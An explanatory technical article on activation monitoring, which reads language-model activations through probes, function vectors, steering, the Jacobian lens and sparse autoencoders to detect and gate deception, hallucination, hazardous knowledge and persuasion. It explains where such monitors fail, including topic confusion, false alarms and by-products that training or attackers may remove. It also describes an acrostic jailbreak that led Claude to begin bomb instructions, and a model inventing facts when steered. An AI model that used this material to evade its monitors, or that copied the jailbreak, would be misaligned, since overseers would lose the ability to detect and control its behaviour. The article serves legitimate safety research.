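# Detecting and gating dangerous operations inside a language model by reading its activations

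## How a model's internal operation can be read

Activation monitoring is the practice of reading a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text, to find out what the model is doing. Most safety checks on language models instead examine the text of the user's request or the model's answer and either allow or block it. Researchers train small classifiers on activations to detect, for instance, whether a model is deceiving its user, and developers can connect such a classifier to a mechanism that stops or alters the answer. Google DeepMind already runs such classifiers on Gemini, its main language model, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

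Reading a model's activations is appealing largely because it costs less than having a second language model check every conversation, which can double the bill if the second model is as capable as the first. The first model already computes its activations in order to answer, so a monitor that uses them adds only the cost of a small classifier. Wording is also easy to disguise, and the hope is that the computation behind it is harder to disguise, though how far this is true depends on what information the activations contain.

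### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so it produces about 131,000 numbers for each token and tens of millions for a page of text.

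Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each token's list on its own and often supplies stored facts. The running total is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless something cancels it, so a researcher who finds a property in a middle layer can expect it to matter in later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one,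 appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A single number in the list rarely rises just when the model lies, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts at once, which Barez and colleagues discuss as polysemanticity. Researchers therefore mostly look for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations along which some property varies. Many of the 4,096 numbers each contribute a little to a direction.

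### Topic and operation

Suppose one user asks a model to summarise a court judgment on an investment fraud, and another asks it to write the letter that will draw in the next victim. The requests share a topic and much of their vocabulary, but the operation, meaning what the model is doing with the content, is explaining in the first case and deceiving in the second. A model can also deceive without discussing finance. In a romance scam, it may play a devoted lover for dozens of messages before anyone mentions money, and a detector of financial talk would have nothing to detect until then.

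A detector meant to catch harmful content can easily end up detecting a topic instead. The usual method is to run a collection of harmful texts and a collection of harmless ones through the model and train a classifier on the activations. If the harmful texts are about ethnic groups and the harmless ones are about cooking, the classifier can score well by detecting talk of ethnic groups. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a persistent fault of activation monitors: a detector trained on hate speech also flags benign discussion of ethnic cultures. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in monitors for chemical and biological weapons, where a few sensitive terms in a legitimate exchange can set off an alarm. Adding more harmless examples from the same field had not fixed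 the problem. He and colleagues improved results by requiring the detector to find evidence in several stretches of a conversation before it raises an alarm, though their version still does worse on long professional discussions with many technical terms.

*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, makes a distinction close to the one between topic and operation. Representation engineering is their name for research that tries to read and change whole patterns of activation rather than single neurons. They separate "concepts", such as truthfulness or emotion, from "functions", which are processes such as lying and power-seeking, and they collect activations differently for each. For a concept, they show the model texts that contain it in different amounts and ask the model how much of it each text contains. For a function, they have the model respond to one prompt that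 calls for the function and a matching prompt that does not, and compare the activations at every token of the two responses. A model may well be in a different state when judging a lie than when telling one, and only the second procedure is aimed at the state it is in when telling one.

### Function vectors and task vectors

Trying to detect and gate an operation inside a model is worthwhile only if the operation has a stable form there. The early evidence that it can have one dates from 2023 and concerns very simple tasks.

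Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow" without being told to name a colour. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model condenses such examples into a single vector. They ran the model on examples followed by a dummy word and an arrow, and copied the final arrow's activation at a middle layer. Then they ran the model on a real query and an arrow, without examples, and replaced the arrow's activation with the copy. Across 18 tasks, the model kept about 80–90% of the accuracy it reached with the examples. With neither the examples nor the copied vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

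In a second experiment, the injected vector largely overrode conflicting examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the model how to return the last item of a list, but the vector came from prompts about returning the first item, the model returned the first item 78% of the time. With past-tense examples and a vector for "-ing" forms, it produced "-ing" forms 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found something similar with a different method. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated any task. Then, for one attention head at a time (heads are the parallel units that make up each attention layer), they replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. In GPT-J, an older open model with 448 heads,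 they summed the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to get the function vector. Adding this vector at the last token of a prompt without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

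This is evidence about operations because the vector does not contain the answer. The same antonym vector yields a different word for each query, and it works in ordinary sentences unlike the prompts it came from. Its effect drops sharply when Todd and colleagues add it in late layers, so they infer that it triggers computation in the layers that follow and does not perform the computation itself.

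Fraud is much more complex than producing antonyms, however. Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, whereas persuasion runs over paragraphs, has no correct output to check against, and mixes with informing and flattering. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors and task vectors capture similar representations, and that effective ones tend to appear only at certain key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. A monitor that reads the wrong token could therefore miss an operation that is represented two tokens later. In the same experiments, function vectors failed to induce tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) notes that work of this kind does not, by itself, distinguish a fixed signal for a task from an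 operation whose representation changes with the input.

### Directions, probes and steering

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Imagine a model whose activations have three numbers instead of 4,096. A researcher records activations while the model persuades, and their mean is (2, 3, 1). While the model informs, the mean is (1, 1, 1). The difference-of-means direction is

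$$d = (2,3,1) - (1,1,1) = (1,2,0)$$

The detector scores an activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the products. The average persuading activation scores 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and the average informing one scores 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The midpoint, 5.5, can serve as the threshold. A new activation, (2, 2, 1), scores 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, which is above 5.5, so the detector flags it as persuasion.

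The third number in the direction is zero because the two sets of examples had the same average there. If that number tracks how much a text is about finance, the zero comes from carefully matching the two sets on that topic. Without that matching, the persuasive examples might all have been sales pitches for investments, with a mean of (2, 3, 4). The direction would then be (1, 2, 3), the two averages would score 20 and 6, and the midpoint would be 13. A neutral explanation of bond yields, with activation (1, 1, 4), would score 15 and be flagged, while a persuasive text about gardening, with activation (2, 3, 1), would score 11 and be missed. The detector would still look excellent on held-out examples from the same collection, because persuasion and finance always occur together there.

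A linear probe has the same form but gets its weights by training. A learning algorithm takes many labelled activations and adjusts a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ to bring $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ as close as possible to the labels, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a whole prompt, the basic probe in Kramár and colleagues' work averages $w \cdot x$ over all the tokens. The researcher chooses the threshold separately, and this choice determines how many harmless cases the probe flags for each dangerous one it catches. More elaborate probes combine tokens in other ways, which matters mainly for long conversations.

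Steering uses a direction to write instead of to read. During a run, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

With $\alpha = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, the flagged activation (2, 2, 1) becomes (1.5, 1, 1) and its score falls from 6 to 3.5, on the informing side of the threshold. A suitable $\alpha$ has to be found by trial and error. Zou and colleagues also describe projection, which removes the whole component along the direction. Here it would give (0.8, −0.4, 1), with a score of 0. An ordinary informing activation scores 3, so removing a direction completely can push a model's activations outside their usual range.

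The probe score drops to 3.5 because subtracting a direction always lowers the score along that direction, whatever the model then writes. The lower score therefore doesn't show that steering affected persuasion, which can only be measured in the text.

All of these methods need labelled examples, so they find only what someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a set that is often many times larger than the number of entries in the activation. Researchers then look at which texts activate a given direction and try to name it. If the name fits, they have found a feature, such as one for flattery or French. By mid-2024, researchers had extracted features this way from models with billions of parameters. The weakness for monitoring is that nobody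 controls which features turn up. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders are expensive to train and do not guarantee finding the particular safety-relevant concept that a policy needs. Barez and colleagues also point out that some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some differ from one training run to the next.

### Decoding, use and control

Three claims about a direction are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence: that a property can be decoded from the activations, that the model can use that information to produce its output, and that changing the activations along the direction can change the model's behaviour.

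A probe's high score is not enough to show that it decodes the intended property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may instead be identifying the word, since most words belong mostly to one category. A good check is to give a simpler classifier the same task. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) trained probes to decode a speaker's intent and compared them with a classifier given only the words, without their order, testing both on phrasings absent from training. In the base versions of two open models, the probes scored 0.99 while the word-based classifier stayed at chance. This is strong evidence that the probes used more than vocabulary, though the prompts were short and constructed.

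He and colleagues fine-tuned a model to read encoded text, then applied a harmful-intent probe that they had trained on the original model. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, was up to 0.9885 on encoded text and 0.9990 on plain text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before the fine-tuning, when the model could not read the ciphers, the AUROC on encoded text was only about 0.6. So the probe depends on what the model has understood and very little on how the text is spelled. This does not show that the probe detects an operation, because it could be detecting the text's topic, which is also preserved by encryption.

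Saying that a model uses information is a stronger claim than saying that its activations contain it. Zou and colleagues tested Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. By the standard scoring, which takes the answer that the model rates most probable, the largest model was right 29.9% of the time. A truthfulness direction read from its activations picked the right answer in 65.9–69.8% of cases, depending on the examples used to find the direction. The activations therefore contained information that the standard answers did not reflect. Zou and colleagues call this gap dishonesty, which seems to go beyond the evidence. Asking the same model to say in words how truthful each answer was already raised the figure to 59.2%, and a poor way of eliciting answers would produce much of the same gap. To find out whether a model relies on a direction,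 researchers have to remove it and see how the model's behavior changes, a test they have taken furthest with refusals.

Steering can also work where decoding fails. Nadaf (2026), in the single-author preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted function vectors for 12 tasks in six models and compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to an intermediate activation to see which words it makes likely. In 10 of 72 cases, steering worked although the logit lens could not recover the right answer at any layer, and in 5 of those 10 a small trained network could not recover it either. Nadaf had expected the opposite pattern, where the answer is readable but steering fails, and found it in 3 cases. A failed reading is therefore not proof of absence. The result has limited relevance to monitors because Nadaf tried to decode the answer word, and training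 a probe to tell which task is under way is a different and possibly easier problem.

The evidence a safeguard needs depends on what it does. An alarm needs only decodability, because a correlation is enough as long as it holds on real traffic. A safeguard that steers the model needs evidence of control. How long either safeguard will last depends partly on whether the model uses the information the probe reads. If a probe detects a by-product that the model can do without, further training or an attacker may remove the by-product and leave the dangerous behaviour unchanged.

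### Alarms, gates and the arithmetic of rare events

A probe with a threshold is a detector, which raises an alarm but doesn't act on it. A gate acts on the reading by stopping the answer, substituting a refusal, steering the activations, or holding back a tool call until a condition is met. Published results often concern only the detector. Rozenfeld and colleagues, for example, describe rules that can stop a model, replace its output or steer it, but they evaluate only detection. Good detection doesn't guarantee that a gate will work well. False alarms also have different consequences, since one in a log takes a reviewer a minute to check, while one at a gate refuses a legitimate user. Kramár and colleagues, who must distinguish attacks on computer systems from ordinary security work, gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic when they set their thresholds.

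Dangerous exchanges are rare, so most of a probe's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. If 100 of a million exchanges are dangerous, a probe with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% will catch 95 of them. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,900 exchanges, which is 9,999 false alarms, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms will be real.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
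|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | about 49% |

Catching more of the dangerous exchanges would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. A probe that caught all 100 at a 1% false positive rate would still be wrong in 99 alarms out of 100. That share depends mostly on the false positive rate, which needs to be far below 1%, and AUROC barely reflects performance in that range. He and colleagues started from an earlier probe with an already high AUROC of 0.974. At a fixed 1% false positive rate, their changes still raised the share of harmful exchanges caught by 35.55% relative to earlier methods.

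The false positive rate also varies with the traffic. Rozenfeld and colleagues measured rates between 0 and 2% on harmless conversations that they had written to resemble misuse. On two collections of ordinary conversations, the same system flagged 8.8% of one and 0.8% of the other. Over a million exchanges, those two rates would produce 88,000 and 8,000 false alarms. A rate measured on a test set is therefore weak evidence of the rate in a deployment unless it is also measured on that deployment's own users.

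One remedy is a cascade, in which the probe, which needs little compute, passes the exchanges it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier. In the example, the second classifier would have to examine only about 1% of the traffic. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, about 100 false alarms and 85 real cases would remain, few enough for a human team to review. This estimate assumes that the second classifier does well on the same harmless exchanges that the probe wrongly flagged. If the same alarming vocabulary triggers both, far more of the 9,999 false alarms will reach the team.

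## Retrieving: what activations show about the knowledge a model is recalling

Some language models already contain a gate of this kind, although no engineer designed it. Chat training teaches them to decline questions they lack the information to answer, and whether they decline depends partly on whether they recognise the person or thing in the question.

### Features for known and unknown entities

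Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this recognition in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between. Then they recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active on the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

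$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_{\text{known}}$ is the share of known entities on which the feature is active, and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ is the same share for unknown entities. To find a feature for known entities in general, not just famous athletes, they computed the score separately for each of the four entity types and chose the feature with the highest minimum score. They found the unknown-entity feature the same way, with the sign reversed.

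The two best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", and the other on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A film title and its altered version share a topic and most of their wording, so the features must depend on something else, probably whether the model has knowledge to retrieve.

Ferrando and colleagues used steering to test whether the features affect behaviour. They asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown entities and counted how often it declined to answer for lack of knowledge. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised this to almost 100%. Adding the known-entity direction lowered it slightly, and in one example the model then made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The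 added vectors were also about twice as long as the activations they modified, and a change that large reveals little about what the direction does in normal use. Better evidence came from editing the weights so that no layer could write the unknown-entity direction into the residual stream. Refusals then fell sharply without any added vector.

The direction also seems to affect retrieval. In the 2B model, certain attention heads in later layers retrieve facts from the last token of a name, and they attend to that token more for known entities than for unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities.

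### The default of declining

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a counter-intuitive finding: Claude declines by default, and something has to suppress that default before it answers. Its researchers had studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how strongly the features active on one prompt raise or lower one another. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognise, and traced its apology back through these steps:

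1. The chat format activates a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". These are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something.
2. The unfamiliar name activates features for unknown names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the model apologises.
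4. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Its original training on ordinary text rewards guessing, and declining comes from later training. Ferrando and colleagues' results fit this account. The features they found with autoencoders trained on the base model also controlled refusals in the chat model, so chat training had probably connected an existing form of recognition to a new behaviour.

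The researchers tested the circuit by changing features during a run. When they boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to the account, boosting the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

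The gate fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it said that it could not name a paper with confidence. On the Karpathy question, some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly, the model eventually declined to answer. Recognising the name had probably suppressed its default of declining, even though it had no paper to recall. Familiarity with a name is a rough proxy for knowing a particular fact about the person, and it is least reliable when the model knows something about them but not what the user asked.

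Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal tied more closely to the particular answer. They excluded questions that a chat version of Gemma 2B declined to answer, then searched for features whose activity just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.732, which is well above chance but far too low for a gate. The feature is also active on ordinary web text about undisclosed information, such as a report of a fire whose cause is still under investigation. A request to summarise such a report could raise the reading even if the model summarised it perfectly.

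### Detecting invented names as the model writes them

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so reading the activations once, before the answer starts, can't show which parts are invented. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to score every token as the model produces it. The probes cover only entities, such as people, dates, places and citations, because an entity occupies specific tokens, while a false claim may not be recognisable until the end of a sentence.

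To get labels, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers on subjects including medicine, history and law. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then marked each entity in the answers as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information, and the last two counted as invented. A linear probe at a late layer learned to predict the label from each token's activation. Only some tokens of an invented entity may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002", so part of the training pushed the probe to score at least one token of each invented entity high and every token of a supported one low.

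On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version with small trainable additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, the best-known alternative, samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. It reached 0.71 and takes much more computation, because the model has to answer repeatedly. Obeso and colleagues concentrated on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the main tests on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from replacing the linear probe with a small neural network.

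The labels also contain errors. A human annotator agreed with them in 84% of 50 sampled cases. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as errors. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be correct, and some of its apparent successes may repeat labelling errors.

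The probe's score also doesn't establish what the probe detects. It worked on answers written by other models, so a model's activations carry the signal even when the model is only processing text it didn't write. The probe may therefore respond to entities that look unsupported, whatever their source, rather than to the act of inventing them. It also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although it was trained only on entities. This uncertainty hardly matters to a user who wants to know which names to check, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know whether a model is retrieving something or making it up.

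As a proof of concept, Obeso and colleagues used the detector as a gate, making the model abstain when the risk of invention is high. Such a gate is difficult to use on long answers because false alarms add up. If a probe wrongly flags 5% of genuine entities and its errors are independent, an answer with 40 genuine names and dates has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. These errors would be much more tolerable if the system highlighted doubtful names for the reader instead of stopping the answer.

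### Recall and reasoning

A model can answer a mathematics problem by working it out or by remembering a similar one, and the two answers may look the same. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the difference in the activations of four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2). They collected questions that call for reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, and questions that call for recall, such as trivia. For MMLU-Pro, a mixed collection of exam questions, they had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question needs. The direction in the title is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the question.

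This direction separated the groups across subjects, question formats and two languages, English and Chinese. Position along it also varied by degree. In the base version of Llama 3, it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings, and programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary. The variety of subjects makes it less likely that the direction merely separates mathematics from the humanities. But the labels describe what a question requires, and the activations come from before the answer begins. A probe along this direction would therefore predict the kind of processing a question requires, which the model may not carry out.

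Steering provides evidence about the processing itself. After tuning the steering strength on separate data, Hong and colleagues pushed activations towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions. Accuracy rose in most cases, but by very different amounts. On the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 2 went from 29.2% to 44.7%, but Mistral only from 20.8% to 21.7%. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. The experimenters chose the direction of the push based on which kind of question they knew each dataset contained, whereas a gate would have to identify the kind of question without being told.

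Another experiment comes closer to identifying recall. It used GSM8K, a common math test, and GSM-Symbolic, a set of variants of GSM8K problems with changed numbers and other details. Pushing activations away from reasoning hurt performance more on the variants than on the originals, where a slight push even improved it. Hong and colleagues infer that the models may have seen GSM8K in training and answer some of its problems from memory. This is plausible, because remembered answers don't help once the numbers change.

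A direction found in one version of a model may not work in the next. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question, but notes that analyzing one state of a model cannot show whether the direction stays the same after further training. At least one training method already relies on a fixed copy of the direction.

### The Jacobian lens

For safety, which knowledge a model has activated often matters more than whether it is recalling at all. The logit lens can help identify that knowledge by converting an activation into a list of likely words. It assumes that a number in the activation means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last, which is often false in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for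 differences between layers.

The method asks what would happen to the final activation if someone changed an intermediate one slightly. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes for a small change in each input number. For layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts, and over the tokens $t$ at which the change occurs and the same or later tokens $t'$ at which it has an effect:

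$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{t \le t'}\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum.

The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and then applies the usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The norm rescales the result, $W_U$ turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

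Imagine activations with only two numbers, where the output step treats the first as support for "weather" and the second as support for "phishing". If later layers usually cancel the first number and write its value into the second, then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens would read the activation (3, 0) as "weather", and the Jacobian lens would read it as "phishing".

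The method must average the Jacobian over many prompts, because on a single prompt the Jacobian mixes what an activation generally disposes the model to say with how the model uses it in that context. Averaging keeps the general disposition, so the lens can show words that the model never writes. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while the model was counting, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

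The lens reads only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It may also miss facts that a model retrieves. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of the lens's word directions can express. According to Anthropic, the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts, and Claude still interacted normally when the researchers prevented it from using the J-space.

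### Hazardous concepts behind a refusal

Two models can refuse the same dangerous requests after very different training. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the Jacobian lens to test whether such models differ internally. The researchers made two versions of Qwen1.5, an open model family from 2024, at each of three sizes. One version received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learned to give harmful answers to the same 1,000 prompts and then received the same safety training. After training, both versions gave harmful answers to less than 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test of refusal.

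Yang and colleagues then gave both versions 800 dangerous prompts in eight categories, including self-harm, cyber abuse and economic crime. They applied the lens at four points in each answer, in layers between 45% and 90% of the way through the model, and kept the 20 highest-ranked words each time. A second language model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged every word. They gave it only the prompt, the prompt's category and the word, not which version the word came from, what that version had answered or what they expected to find.

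The judge first decided whether the word named a concrete harmful concept relevant to the prompt. In a separate pass, it assigned the word one of six roles: recognition of a hazard, harmful goal, operational method, safety measure, benign analysis, or irrelevant. The main count included only concrete words labelled as harmful goals or operational methods. Human annotators checked 700 of the relevance judgments and confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms. They did not check the role labels, which are needed to distinguish recognising a danger from having the means to cause it.

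At all three sizes, the versions with earlier harmful training had more hazardous words in their lists. Yang and colleagues then trained both versions on harmful answers to the 1,000 training prompts and measured how often they gave harmful answers on HarmBench. Early on, this rate rose more in the version with earlier harmful training, but that may partly be relearning, because that version had already learned from the same answers.

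| Qwen1.5 size | Extra hazardous words per list of 20 | Harmful answers after 200 examples: safety training only / earlier harmful training | Harmful answers after 1,000 examples: safety training only / earlier harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 18.5% / 25.4% | 26.7% / 29.6% |
| 4B | 0.11 | 32.9% / 44.8% | 40.7% / 41.0% |
| 7B | 0.07 | 43.3% / 47.3% | 45.8% / 51.5% |

The internal difference is small. In the 4B model, it is one extra word in every nine or ten lists, and in the 7B model it was reversed for cyber abuse and identity-based abuse. The measured difference also depends on the lens. In one training run of the 4B model, it was 0.05 with the logit lens, 0.12 with a Jacobian lens fitted to each version and 0.30 with a lens fitted to the original model and shared by both. In the smallest model, there was no difference with the logit lens. The behavioural gap is clearest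 after 200 examples in the 4B model, where the internal gap is also largest, but three sizes of one model family are too few to show that one gap predicts the other.

Different wording in the refusals could explain part of the difference. After the first token, each version is processing its own answer, so a refusal that mentions a hazard could put hazardous words into the later lists. For six published examples, Yang and colleagues checked that the word shown by the lens appeared in neither the prompt nor the refusal. In one of them, the lens showed "discreet" while the model refused to explain how to hide a camera in a neighbour's house, and the word appeared in the harmful answer the model gave after further training. They chose these examples partly because the word reappeared, so the examples cannot show how often this happens.

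### Recognising a hazard and retrieving it for use

A model has to identify what it is refusing. If "phishing" is active while a model declines to write a phishing email, the concept may be active because the model has recognised the request, begun to retrieve a method, or both. The judge in DANGERLENS cannot distinguish these cases. Within a training run, it assigns the same word on the same prompt the same role in both versions of the model, regardless of how each version uses the concept. Hiding the models' answers from the judge protects its judgment from bias, but also removes the evidence about what each model is doing with the concept.

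Comparing the two versions helps to some extent. Both refuse almost everything, so both must recognise the hazards, and subtracting one version's count from the other's should remove much of what recognition contributes. The remaining difference is evidence for the main claim of Yang and colleagues, that earlier harmful training left a trace. Their phrase "hidden danger" suggests more than this evidence shows, because practice with harmful answers could also have made a model represent hazards more strongly when it recognises them.

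In one case from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same concept accompanied both refusal and compliance. The researchers gave the model a sentence whose initials spelled "bomb" and asked how to make one. The model wrote the word, began to give instructions and broke off after a sentence. The attribution graph suggested that it had assembled the word letter by letter without representing what the whole meant, so a monitor looking for the concept beforehand would have found nothing. Even after the model had written the word, features for bombs were active but those for making a bomb were not. When the researchers activated a bomb-making feature on that word, at ten times the strength it naturally reached later, the model could refuse at once.

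A few words later, as the model began its instructions, the features for making a bomb became active without any intervention. They reached about 80% of the level seen when the model refused a plain request for a bomb. A threshold low enough to catch the instructions would also have flagged the refusal. To separate the two, developers would need to train a probe on both refusals of and compliance with the same request, so that the hazardous concept is present in both.

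## Persuading: probes for persuasion in conversation

A monitor for bomb-making can look for the concept of a bomb, but persuasion has no comparable concept, because a model can persuade people about any subject in ordinary words. Models have also become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI systems shifted people's political attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and raised money for Save the Children more than three times as effectively as professional canvassers.

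In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes to track persuasion turn by turn through a conversation. They describe this as the first use of probes on persuasion.

### What the probes predict

The researchers trained their probes on activations from a late layer of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. One probe predicts whether the persuader succeeds. Another predicts the persuader's strategy, using Aristotle's division into appeals to logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility. Five more each estimate one of the listener's "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each probe has separate weights for each class and gives the classes probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers usually applied the probes after each turn, when the activation can reflect the whole conversation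 so far.

GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, simulating both the persuader and the listener, and about 100 examples per class were enough to train the probes. But every conversation includes a persuader, so none of the probes learned to distinguish persuasion from its absence. The success probe separates attempts that worked from attempts that failed. The strategy probe divides its probability among three kinds of appeal even when someone only says hello. In one dialogue it gave credibility a moderately high probability for the first ten turns, before the persuader had made any clear appeal of that kind. A probe for detecting attempts would also need training examples without persuasion, preferably on the same topics.

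### Results on synthetic and human dialogues

Jaipersaud and colleagues tested the probes on two existing datasets. DailyPersuasion contains conversations of about ten turns between GPT-powered agents, such as one in which a friend talks a gamer into volunteering at a food bank. PersuasionForGood contains conversations between people, averaging 20 turns, in which one participant asks another to donate part of their study payment to Save the Children.

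| Probe | Standard it was compared with | Result against prompting Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Donation decisions (human dialogues); GPT-4's labels (synthetic dialogues) | Nearly the same best performance |
| Strategy | Answers from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model | Closer to the standard at most turns |
| Personality | Personality scores supplied with the human dialogues | Better for extraversion, worse for conscientiousness |

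On the synthetic dialogues, the success probe reached an AUROC of 1 at the second-to-last turn. In a separate test, it classified 95% of whole conversations and 91% of the listener's individual turns correctly. Most of those conversations end in success, which makes the 95% less impressive. Another version of the probe predicted success so readily that it classified only 68% of individual turns correctly, yet it scored 97% on whole conversations.

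Because both datasets contained few failed attempts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more of them. A probe could therefore gain some accuracy by recognising GPT-4.1's style. Style is unlikely to explain all of the probe's accuracy, since a difference in style would show from the first turn, and the probe did poorly on early turns.

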